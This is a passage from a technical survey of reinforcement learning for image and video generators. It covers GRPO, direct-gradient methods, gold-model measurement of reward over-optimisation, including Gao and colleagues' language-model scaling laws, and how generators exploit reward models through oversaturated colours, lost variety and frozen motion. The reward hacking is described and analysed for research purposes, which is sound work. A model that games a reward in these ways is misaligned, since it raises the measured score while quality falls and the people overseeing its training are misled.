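The function clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is now a small constant. Once a step with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, raising its likelihood further brings no gain. Xue and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 and make four updates per batch. With one update per batch, ρ is always 1 and clipping has no effect. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that GRPO then reduces to a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty.

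The KL penalty takes little computation at each step. Both versions of the generator draw x_{t−1} from bell curves of the same width, so the divergence is the squared distance between their centres, divided by 2σ²h. The penalty therefore grows as the generator's predicted direction moves away from the original's. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for rewards based on counting objects or reading text, and to 0.01 for PickScore. Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out by default because it made little difference in their tests. Researchers disagree about whether it prevents over-optimisation.

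*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, so a step that spoiled a hand gets full credit if the image did well overall. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from a half-finished image. Each step's credit then depends on how the actual reward compares with the critic's prediction at that step. With the same number of images per round, the critic raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for GRPO and 0.55 for DDPO. On the larger SD3.5-Medium, the critic method reached 0.98 and GRPO reached 0.96, while DDPO diverged. The drawback of the method is that the critic is another large network that has to be trained.

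### What policy gradients achieve and cost

GRPO can greatly raise a generator's scores. Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. The gains extended beyond the training prompts. Training on 60 kinds of object raised the score on 20 other kinds from 0.64 to 0.90, and training on pictures of two to four objects raised accuracy with five or six from 13% to 48%. These rewards came from an object detector and a text reader, so the results show how well the method optimises a fairly reliable reward. With PickScore as the reward, the average PickScore rose from 21.7 to 23.3. By PickScore's formula, a picture scoring 1.6 points higher than another should be preferred about 83% of the time.

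Generating the images takes much of the computation. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images per prompt and ran on 24 A800 processors. Cutting the denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training made it more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Images made in 10 steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but the method needs only their relative scores. The shortcut would presumably not work with a reward model that can't rank such images accurately.

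Xue and colleagues trained flow-based image generators on 32 H800 processors and text-to-video generators on 64. In each round, they generated 12 images for each of 32 prompts and trained on a random 60% of the denoising steps. They also tried generating up to 256 images per prompt and applying GRPO to only the eight best and eight worst. The generator learned more from each update, but this method required many more images, so they left it as an option.

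Choosing a reward model was harder for video because VideoScore's scores and VideoReward's score for fit to the prompt were too unstable to train on. Training HunyuanVideo on VideoReward's remaining scores, for looks and motion, raised the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper reports this as a 181% improvement, but a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so only the rise of 2.48 points is meaningful. Artists who compared outputs on 200 prompts preferred the trained version.

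When Xue and colleagues use several rewards, they calculate an advantage from each and add the advantages. Adding raw scores would let the reward with the widest spread dominate.

### Following the reward's gradient

A policy gradient learns from one number per image. If the reward model is differentiable, its gradient also gives the direction in which every pixel should change to raise the score. Direct-gradient methods use the update

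θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ r(x_0(θ), c),

where x_0(θ) is the finished output as a function of the generator's weights. The chain rule carries the gradient from the score to the pixels, and from there back through the denoising steps to the weights.

Backpropagating through every denoising step would take too much memory, so these methods backpropagate through only some of them. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, uses a single late step. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues in 2023, can use the last K steps. DRaFT-V, from Wu and colleagues, applies this approach to video, with VideoRM as the reward model. The generator starts from noise and runs without recording gradients until K steps remain. At each of those K steps, it predicts the finished clip, a decoder turns the prediction into frames, and VideoRM scores them. Between reward updates, the generator also trains on pairs of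 prompts and videos with its original loss, which should help preserve its existing abilities.

Wu and colleagues set K to 10. Larger values made the results worse, while even K = 1 worked well. Since the last steps mostly determine fine detail, a small K may do less to correct a clip's layout or overall movement. One training step took 2.3 seconds, versus 8.8 seconds for InstructVideo, an earlier method that scores separate frames with HPSv2. The reward model may account for some of the speedup, because VideoRM scores an eight-frame clip in 1.3 seconds and HPSv2 takes about 5. The clips had only 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. For longer and sharper video, decoding becomes an obstacle, which latent reward models avoid.

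The gradient can also steer generation without any training. Liu and colleagues replace the direction v at each step with

v − w · t/(1 − t) · ∇r(x_t, c),

where w sets the strength and r is a latent reward model. Users can weight the three qualities as they like for each clip. With all the weight on fit to the prompt, the steered clips beat unsteered ones on that quality 70% of the time, by VideoReward's scores. With the weight split between looks and motion, they won on those qualities 86% and 93% of the time but on fit to the prompt only 27%.

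### Comparing the routes

| Route | Main cost | Needs a differentiable reward | Exposure to the reward model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n outputs for each one kept, at every use | No | Errors on outputs the original generator already makes |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Making and labelling the pairs once | No | Errors in those labels |
| DDPO and GRPO | New outputs and scores throughout training | No | Any error that raises the score of a sampled output |
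| ReFL and DRaFT | New outputs, plus memory for the gradient | Yes | Any direction in which a small change raises the score |

Xue and colleagues compared the training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using HPSv2.1 as the reward in one set of runs and CLIP in another. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Reward | Original | Online DPO | DDPO | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
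| HPSv2.1 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.418 | 0.421 |

ReFL and GRPO raised the reward far more than DPO did. GRPO raised it slightly more than ReFL, even though ReFL used the reward model's gradient. These are the rewards that each method trained on, so a higher figure doesn't mean better pictures. DPO's tiny gains may also be partly due to its settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, where each method used groups of the same size, online DPO did better than imitation and reward-weighted regression but worse than GRPO. However, it was sensitive to β and collapsed when β was very small.

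Access to the gradient plausibly makes a reward model's weaknesses easier to exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* attributes this hypothesis to an earlier study, which proposed reinforcement learning as the safer choice. Liu and colleagues likewise say that a generator might exploit VideoReward because the reward model is differentiable. But their Flow-DPO runs used VideoReward only to label pairs, and the derived version still raised its scores for looks while following the prompt less closely. A generator can evidently exploit a reward model's weaknesses without the gradient, though the gradient may let it do so in fewer steps.

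In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. The developers of the video generator SkyReels-V2, for example, had reported better results from online DPO than from fixed pairs. Research has since shifted towards GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since mid-2025 in work based on Flow-GRPO, including work on text-to-video and image-to-video generation. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists others, such as T2I-R1 and SimpleAR, that apply GRPO to generators that build an image piece by piece, as language models build text. The number of papers may not reflect commercial practice, because DPO remains much cheaper to run and a company can use more than one method on the same generator.

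## How over-optimisation is measured

To find the point where outputs stop improving, researchers have to check real quality many times during training, which is expensive with human raters. Detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 1,050 judgements, so following one run through 20 checkpoints takes 21,000. For video, at fifty cents a judgement, that costs $10,500, and studying the effect of the reward model's size or data requires many runs. Researchers therefore simulate the human rater for these checks as well. They choose one reward model, call its score the gold reward, and treat that score as the true quality throughout the experiment.

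### A gold model and its proxies

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this method for language models. The gold model was an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They kept a tenth of the 100,000 labelled pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

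They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Because the gold score was not used in the optimisation, it shows how the quantity that the proxy was supposed to predict changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that mismatch.

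### The two curves

In these experiments, the gold score first rises and later falls. Gao and colleagues plot it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. They set the original model's average score to zero. For best-of-n, the curve that fits is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the rise slows and reverses.

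Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.00 at d = 2, falls back to 0.75 at d = 3 and reaches zero at d = 4, where the chosen answers are no better than the original model's average. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means choosing from about 147 answers and d = 4 from about 24 million.

With the same constants, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e³, or about 20, and returns to zero at about 55. The two peaks can't be compared, because real constants are fitted separately for each method. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start of training.

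Over-optimisation begins when the gold score peaks, but the outputs remain better than the original model's for some time afterwards. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test for image generators. It defines a proxy as hackable if a generator that maximises it can earn a lower true reward than the original generator. In the best-of-n example, the gold score falls below the original model's only after d = 4.

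Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its advance prediction for values up to 60,000. This extended d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores is harder to predict than the gold score itself.

### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. When optimisation selects outputs with high proxy scores, the expected rise in the gold score is the rise in the proxy score multiplied by

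Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but only 0.8 times as fast. A rise of 2 in the proxy score then brings a rise of 1.6 in the gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. They associate β with this kind of error, and they associate noise with the part of the proxy's rise that α does not match.

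### What moves the peak

A larger proxy delays the fall. In both methods, β decreased smoothly as the proxy grew, and α was nearly the same at every size for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β in the example, with α unchanged, would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height.

More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing.

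Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller proxies on the labels, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. This peak score rose in line with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, increasing M from 600 to about 9,700 raises the peak as much as increasing it from 9,700 to about 257,000.

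The formula with √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy and one with ln M explained 99.0%, so those results hardly separate the two. The evidence for √ln M was stronger with larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. In the theory behind the formula, the useful amount of divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a tenfold larger dataset justifies only a little more optimisation.

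The size of the language model mattered less in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d. They tried only these two sizes.

The KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given d. It did raise the proxy score at a given d, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

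They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Composite gold scores for images

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to image generators in *GRPO-Guard*. Their gold score is the mean of three ratios, one for each of the quality models HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Each ratio is the model's average score for the tuned generator divided by its average for the original, so a gold score below 1 means that measured quality has fallen.

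The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with Flow-GRPO, and Flux.1-dev, trained with DanceGRPO, all without a KL penalty. The last column gives the gold score when training uses the paper's clipping rule instead, which reached the same training reward to within 0.2 for PickScore and 0.01 for the others.

| Generator | Reward used in training | Reward before and after | Gold score | Gold score, new clipping |
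|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | Object detector (GenEval) | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-Medium | Text reader | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-Medium | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev | Object detector (GenEval) | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev | Text reader | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

When the detector or the text reader was the reward, the proxy score rose sharply and the gold score fell below the original generator's. Wang and colleagues also tracked PickScore as a gold score throughout these runs, and it declined as the training reward rose. In the detector run on SD3.5-Medium, PickScore fell from 21.5 to 20.4. By PickScore's formula, the original generator's picture should win about 75% of comparisons with a gap of that size.

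Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on gold labels to approximate the gold model, but an object detector used as a proxy is not designed to measure how a picture looks. Part of the fall in the table therefore occurs because the reward leaves out appearance, not because it predicts appearance badly.

The size of a change in the composite also depends on how the three scores are combined. ImageReward contributes about two-thirds of the rise to 1.16 in the PickScore run, because it is divided by its average for the original generator, which is only 1.06, and dividing by a small number magnifies changes. Its zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave its rankings unchanged but lower the composite from 1.16 to 1.11. Standardising each score by its spread, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold score, would avoid this problem.

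In a few tasks, the true reward is known, so no gold model is needed. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) tuned a diffusion model to design DNA sequences. Without a KL penalty, the proxy score reached 1.0 but the true score only 0.76. The paper's method, which includes a penalty, reached a proxy score of 0.989 and a true score of 0.88. This result does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty, because it compares only finished models, and stopping the unpenalised run earlier might also have produced a better true score.

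In an image-generation test of text rendering, reported in the conference supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially. Comparing gold scores at equal proxy scores would show whether the penalty reduces over-optimisation or only delays it.

### No fitted law yet for images or video

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a fitted over-optimisation law for diffusion or video generators. GRPO-Guard's curves show the gold score falling during training, but fitting a scaling law would require varying the size or training data of a proxy, which its experiments don't do.

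Measuring d is one obstacle. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the KL divergence between two diffusion models has no closed form. Researchers can calculate an upper bound by adding up the divergences at each denoising step, but the bound will distort the curve if it is looser in some runs than in others.

Best-of-n avoids this obstacle because its divergence depends only on n, whether the outputs are texts or images. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) used each of five reward models to pick the best of 16, 64 and 256 images, which corresponds to d of about 1.4, 1.8 and 2.1. The images picked using BLIP-2, a vision-language model, got worse as n grew. The paper shows this with example images but does not fit a curve. The same experiment would directly test Gao and colleagues'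 first formula if it included a gold model and a series of proxies trained on the gold model's labels.

### When the gold model shares the proxy's errors

A gold model can reveal only the proxy errors that it doesn't share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a picture's true quality, an error common to both models and an error of its own, all independent and with equal variance. If optimisation selects pictures whose proxy score is 3 points above average, each component of that score contributes 1 point on average. The gold score includes quality and the shared error, so it rises by 2 points on average, although quality rises by only 1. The measured gap between the proxy and gold scores is therefore 1 point, while the gap between the proxy score and true quality is 2. If further training adds a point of shared error but lowers quality by half a point, the gold score will still rise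 while the pictures get worse.

This may be happening in the PickScore row of the table. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, and Mannering and colleagues found the same preference for attractive faces in PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. In Wang and colleagues' examples from this run, faces look nearly identical across random seeds and bodies are out of proportion, even though the gold score of 1.16 suggests a clear improvement. Some of the measured gain may still be real, since PickScore predicts human preferences, but we can't tell from the composite how much.

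Language models provide a clearer case. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes, then used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judge. One kind gives only a verdict on which story is better, and the other reasons first. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often, but story-writing models trained on feedback from the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons.

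The gold model is itself a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as all the others, so some of that advantage may come from resemblance to the gold model. Raychev and colleagues checked part of the result with a different, much larger Qwen3 judge, which preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons. This is consistent with no difference, and even agreement would have been weak confirmation because that judge is from the same family.

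A gold model that scores outputs one at a time, or compares them two at a time, can also miss repetition. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold score began with the same line. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its gold model, an aesthetic scorer, gave high scores to images that were almost identical whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore had a vision-language model check each image for the requested object, and they gave the image a score of zero if the object was missing. This check catches images that lack the requested object, but it would still pass many nearly identical images of that object.

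Choosing a gold model with different training data and a different architecture reduces its overlap with the reward model being optimised. Using several gold models and reporting each score separately helps further, because an average can hide disagreement between them. These steps do not guarantee independence, since reward models are often trained on similar human votes.

### What human checks add

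A human comparison can reveal an error that all the models share. People compared 100 pairs of pictures for each of GRPO-Guard's detector and text tasks. They clearly preferred the pictures made with the new clipping rule, both for image quality and overall, which supports the gold score's ranking of the two versions. The study left out the original generator, so it doesn't show whether people found either version worse than the original, or when quality began to fall. It also left out the PickScore task, where the gold score and the visible results disagree most.

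With 100 judgements and no ties, a standard test has a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a preference of about 66 to 34, so a study of this size could easily miss a smaller decline. A developer with a limited budget can use the gold score to follow the whole run and collect human judgements on only three versions of the generator: the original, the one with the highest gold score and the last. If people prefer the original to the version with the highest gold score, the gold score did not reflect the decline in quality.

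Human raters also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from its labels, not how far the labels depart from what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Similarly, a rater glancing at a picture can be impressed by it and miss a fault that a closer look would reveal.

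Like a gold model, raters who judge one pair at a time can miss repetition, because a face that looks fine once may appear in every picture. Raters can see the loss of variety when they are shown a set of outputs from each generator, made from the same prompts with several seeds.

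## What generators learn to exploit

A falling gold score shows that a generator's outputs are getting worse, but not what is wrong with them. To find out, researchers can train a generator on a single reward, track several other scores and look at the images. Hong and colleagues did this with Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026). Janus-Pro generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

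### One reward at a time

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of three rewards. HPS v2 predicts which image people will prefer. Grounding DINO, an object detector, rewards images in which it finds the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS v2 with Grounding DINO. The researchers tracked eight scores throughout, including the three rewards.

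Training on a reward mainly raised that reward's score and the scores most like it. Training on HPS also raised the Aesthetic Score, which rates an image's looks without considering the prompt, but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps, so its published curves end there. Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised that reward's score but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

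Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but less accurate objects and positions. Training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes built around one central object, with less variety and realism. A detector does not score the background, and a plain one probably makes the object easier to find. Liang and colleagues also found that backgrounds became simpler or disappeared in a diffusion model trained on GenEval alone, even when the requested objects were correct.

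Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated because HPS still dominated the training. Liang and colleagues got richer scenes by adding HPS to GenEval, though the generator could still come to rely mainly on the shortcuts if training went on long enough.

Some of the trade-off appears only late in training. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with CLIP as the only reward. After 200 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and its HPS score had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and a second human-preference score was down 4.4%.

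### A second opinion on the pictures

Each score has its own faults, so scores that move in opposite directions do not prove that the pictures got worse. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the picture should show mooncakes. The table gives the ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro (higher is better).

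| Reward used in training | Fit to prompt, 1B | Realism, 1B | Looks, 1B | Fit to prompt, 7B | Realism, 7B | Looks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

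By these ratings, every reward improved the smaller generator in every respect, and even the versions whose Aesthetic Score had fallen looked better. The clearest case of reward hacking is the larger generator trained on HPS, whose images looked better but were less realistic and matched the prompt less well. Training on the detector also made the larger generator's images somewhat less realistic. A weak generator may have so many faults that even a poor reward corrects more than it introduces, while a stronger generator has more good qualities that such a reward can damage. GPT-4o is itself a simulated rater, so people might rank these versions differently.

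### Distorted and duplicated objects

Structural faults appeared in all four runs. Examples include bent tennis rackets, extra limbs, overlapping copies of an object and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues suspected that reward models fail to penalise such faults, so they assembled 202 pairs of images. Each pair has one clean image and one structurally flawed image for the same prompt, and people decided which was which. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half correct.

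| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS and DeQA fall within that range, so they did no better than guessing. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another measure of image quality, did worse than guessing, so they tend to favour the flawed image. A fall in the Aesthetic Score is therefore weak evidence that pictures have got worse.

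The detector and ORM seldom scored the flawed image higher. They usually gave both images the same score, because a chair with a twisted leg still counts as a chair. For one prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, the detector gave both images 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0, while HPS gave the flawed image 0.336 and the clean one 0.329. The images in a pair can differ in other ways too, so HPS may have scored the flawed one higher because of its colours or layout.

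A reward model that can't detect a distortion neither rewards nor penalizes it, so training can favor a change that raises the score even if it also distorts an object. The test therefore better explains why distortions survive training than why they would become more common. Hong and colleagues also tracked scores from ArtifactReward, their own detector of such flaws, and none of the four rewards raised them meaningfully, which confirms that the images did not become cleaner. To show that training adds distortions, researchers would need to count them before and after training.

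ImageReward did clearly better than chance, but none of these runs used it as the reward. Whether a generator trained on it would draw fewer extra limbs is untested.

### How a score can rise without a better picture

Oversaturated colours are easy to see, but a generator can also raise its score through changes that people hardly notice. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels make a classifier give the wrong answer. They measure a reward model's vulnerability by its sharpness,

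S = average of [r(x) − min r(x + ε)],

where r(x) is the score of image x and the minimum covers all changes ε up to a fixed small size. If S is large, a barely visible change can lower the score sharply, which suggests that part of the score depended on details that people would not notice.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by following the gradient of HPSv2, and recorded the sharpness during training. When sharpness was higher, the images scored lower on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations fit the explanation but do not prove it, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Kim and Sim also chose the version of the sharpness measure that correlated best. The explanation suits methods that follow the reward's gradient, since the gradient points directly to such small changes. It accounts less well for the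 saturated colours in the Janus-Pro runs, which are a large and visible change.

Ba and colleagues offer another explanation, based on differences between prompts. When they generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the highest scores varied from prompt to prompt. An image of a grey pebble on grey sand may never score as high as one of a sunset, however well the generator draws it. Once the pebble image is as good as it can be, the generator can raise its score only by exploiting the reward model.

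The underlying problem is that training keeps pushing for a higher reward on every prompt, including those whose images have no real improvement left to make. This has been blamed on methods that set one target C for all prompts and minimise C minus the reward, but C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

### Fewer kinds of picture

Training on a reward also tends to make a generator's outputs more alike. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise the Aesthetic Score. They stopped each run when the score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0, then measured how varied the images were.

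LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between images, so it falls as they become more alike. It was 0.646 for the original generator, 0.601 after training with DDPO and 0.517 with TDPO, another reinforcement-learning method. It changed by less than 0.01 with three of the other methods and rose slightly, to 0.653, with the paper's own method. The Inception Score, which is higher when images show clear objects of many kinds, fell with every method, from 30.3 to between 26.0 and 29.8. Methods that achieve similar gains in reward can therefore reduce variety by very different amounts. All the runs stopped after a modest gain in reward, and longer training could reduce variety further.

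The training objective itself explains why variety shrinks. Most methods maximise the expected reward,

E[r] = Σ p(x) · r(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the generator makes image x for a given prompt. Suppose that it can make three images, with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60. If it makes each equally often, the expected reward is 0.73. If it makes only the first two, the expected reward is 0.795, and if it makes only the first, 0.80. The best strategy is to make the top image every time, even though it beats the runner-up by just 0.01 and people might see no difference between them.

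If two images tied for the top score, a generator could produce them in any proportion and earn the same reward, so the objective would still give no credit for variety. In a diffusion model, variety comes from the random starting noise, but the reward model scores the image from each starting point separately. A generator that turns every starting point into the same top-scoring image therefore earns the maximum reward.

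A KL penalty changes the optimum. If the original generator makes all three images equally often and the penalty is set at β = 0.1, the ideal generator makes the first image 49% of the time, the second 44% and the third 7%. The two images with nearly equal rewards stay nearly equally common, and variety shrinks much less than it would without the penalty.

### Clips that stop moving

The best-documented failure in video is a loss of motion. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied generators that edit existing clips, for example by changing a person's clothes. For each of 120 edited clips, they made three copies with less motion. The first keeps every second frame and shows it twice, the second keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the third repeats the opening frame throughout.

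The researchers scored all four versions with a composite reward for fit to the instruction, similarity to the source clip and consistency between frames. One of the stiller copies scored highest 97% of the time, whereas a random choice would pick one 75% of the time. Without the consistency term, this fell to 62%. The term favours stillness because frames differ less when there is less motion. One measure of consistency rose from 0.869 for the original clips to 0.919 and 0.950 for the first two stiller copies and 1.000 for the frozen copies.

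They then trained two video generators by following the gradient of each of three rewards. The table shows how the amount of motion changed.

| Reward used in training | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow (estimated movement between frames) | −35% | −88% |

Motion fell in five of the six cases. When UniVideo lost 61% of its motion, its videos matched the prompt slightly better, so a developer who checked only prompt fit would have missed the loss. The tests were small, with only eight clips behind the CogVideoX figures. The UniVideo figures cover only clips that moved noticeably at the start, and the reported significance test suggests there were six. Across all the UniVideo clips, the composite reduced motion by 28%. Best-of-n caused no comparable loss, probably because none of the candidates was as still as the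 altered copies.

Text-to-video generators can lose motion too. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on a fixed latent reward model, which scores the compressed clip before the decoder turns it into frames. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of clips with substantial movement fell from 68% to 28%. Image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The subject-consistency score rose from 96.4 to 97.6, as it would if the subject hardly moved. The clips also became more alike, and their spread in the reward model's features, relative to that of real clips, fell from 1.16 to 0.74.

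It is less certain when the motion disappeared, because the paper gives the share of moving clips after 500 steps with a fixed reward as 54% in one place and 67% in another. Su and colleagues blame the loss of motion on the generator drifting away from the clips the reward model was trained on. Drift can't fully explain it, because the reward model already scored generated clips above real ones (0.666 against 0.551) before this training began.

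Reward models that score single frames can also reduce motion. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) reports that clips became static when HPSv3, an image scorer, was the only reward, and that adding a motion reward counteracted this. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) compares applying ImageReward to a clip's last frame with applying it to random frames. With random frames, the measured degree of motion dropped by more than ten percentage points. The paper infers that this happened because ImageReward ignores how frames connect, so training favours the look of each frame over movement.

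Rewarding motion can cause the opposite problem. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, describe flicker and camera shake that raise a motion score while making the clip look worse. They give example clips but no measured rate, so it is unclear how common the fault is.

### Weaknesses that may never be exploited

Tests on altered clips reveal further weaknesses in reward models, but they don't show that generators exploit those weaknesses in training. In the test by Li, Gao and colleagues, VideoReward's motion score was highest for one of the stiller copies 98% of the time, and its average rose from −0.65 for the original clips to −0.13 for the frozen ones. In a separate study, however, 25 human raters preferred the original in 96% of votes, even against the mildest alteration.

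When Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on VideoReward's scores for looks and motion, artists preferred the trained model's videos to the original's, even though training on this motion score might be expected to produce still videos. The generator may rarely have produced clips still enough for training to reinforce, or the score for looks may have counteracted the push toward stillness.

VideoReward's overall score ranked a stiller copy first 76% of the time, and VideoScore did so 80% of the time. Both figures are close to the 75% expected from random choice, so these scores seem insensitive to the loss of motion more than biased toward it. On a different set of clips, a VLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the originals 5.29 out of 7 on average and completely frozen copies 3.71. But it gave the two milder alterations 5.38 and 5.29, so a generator trained on its ratings could lose some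 smoothness of motion without a penalty.

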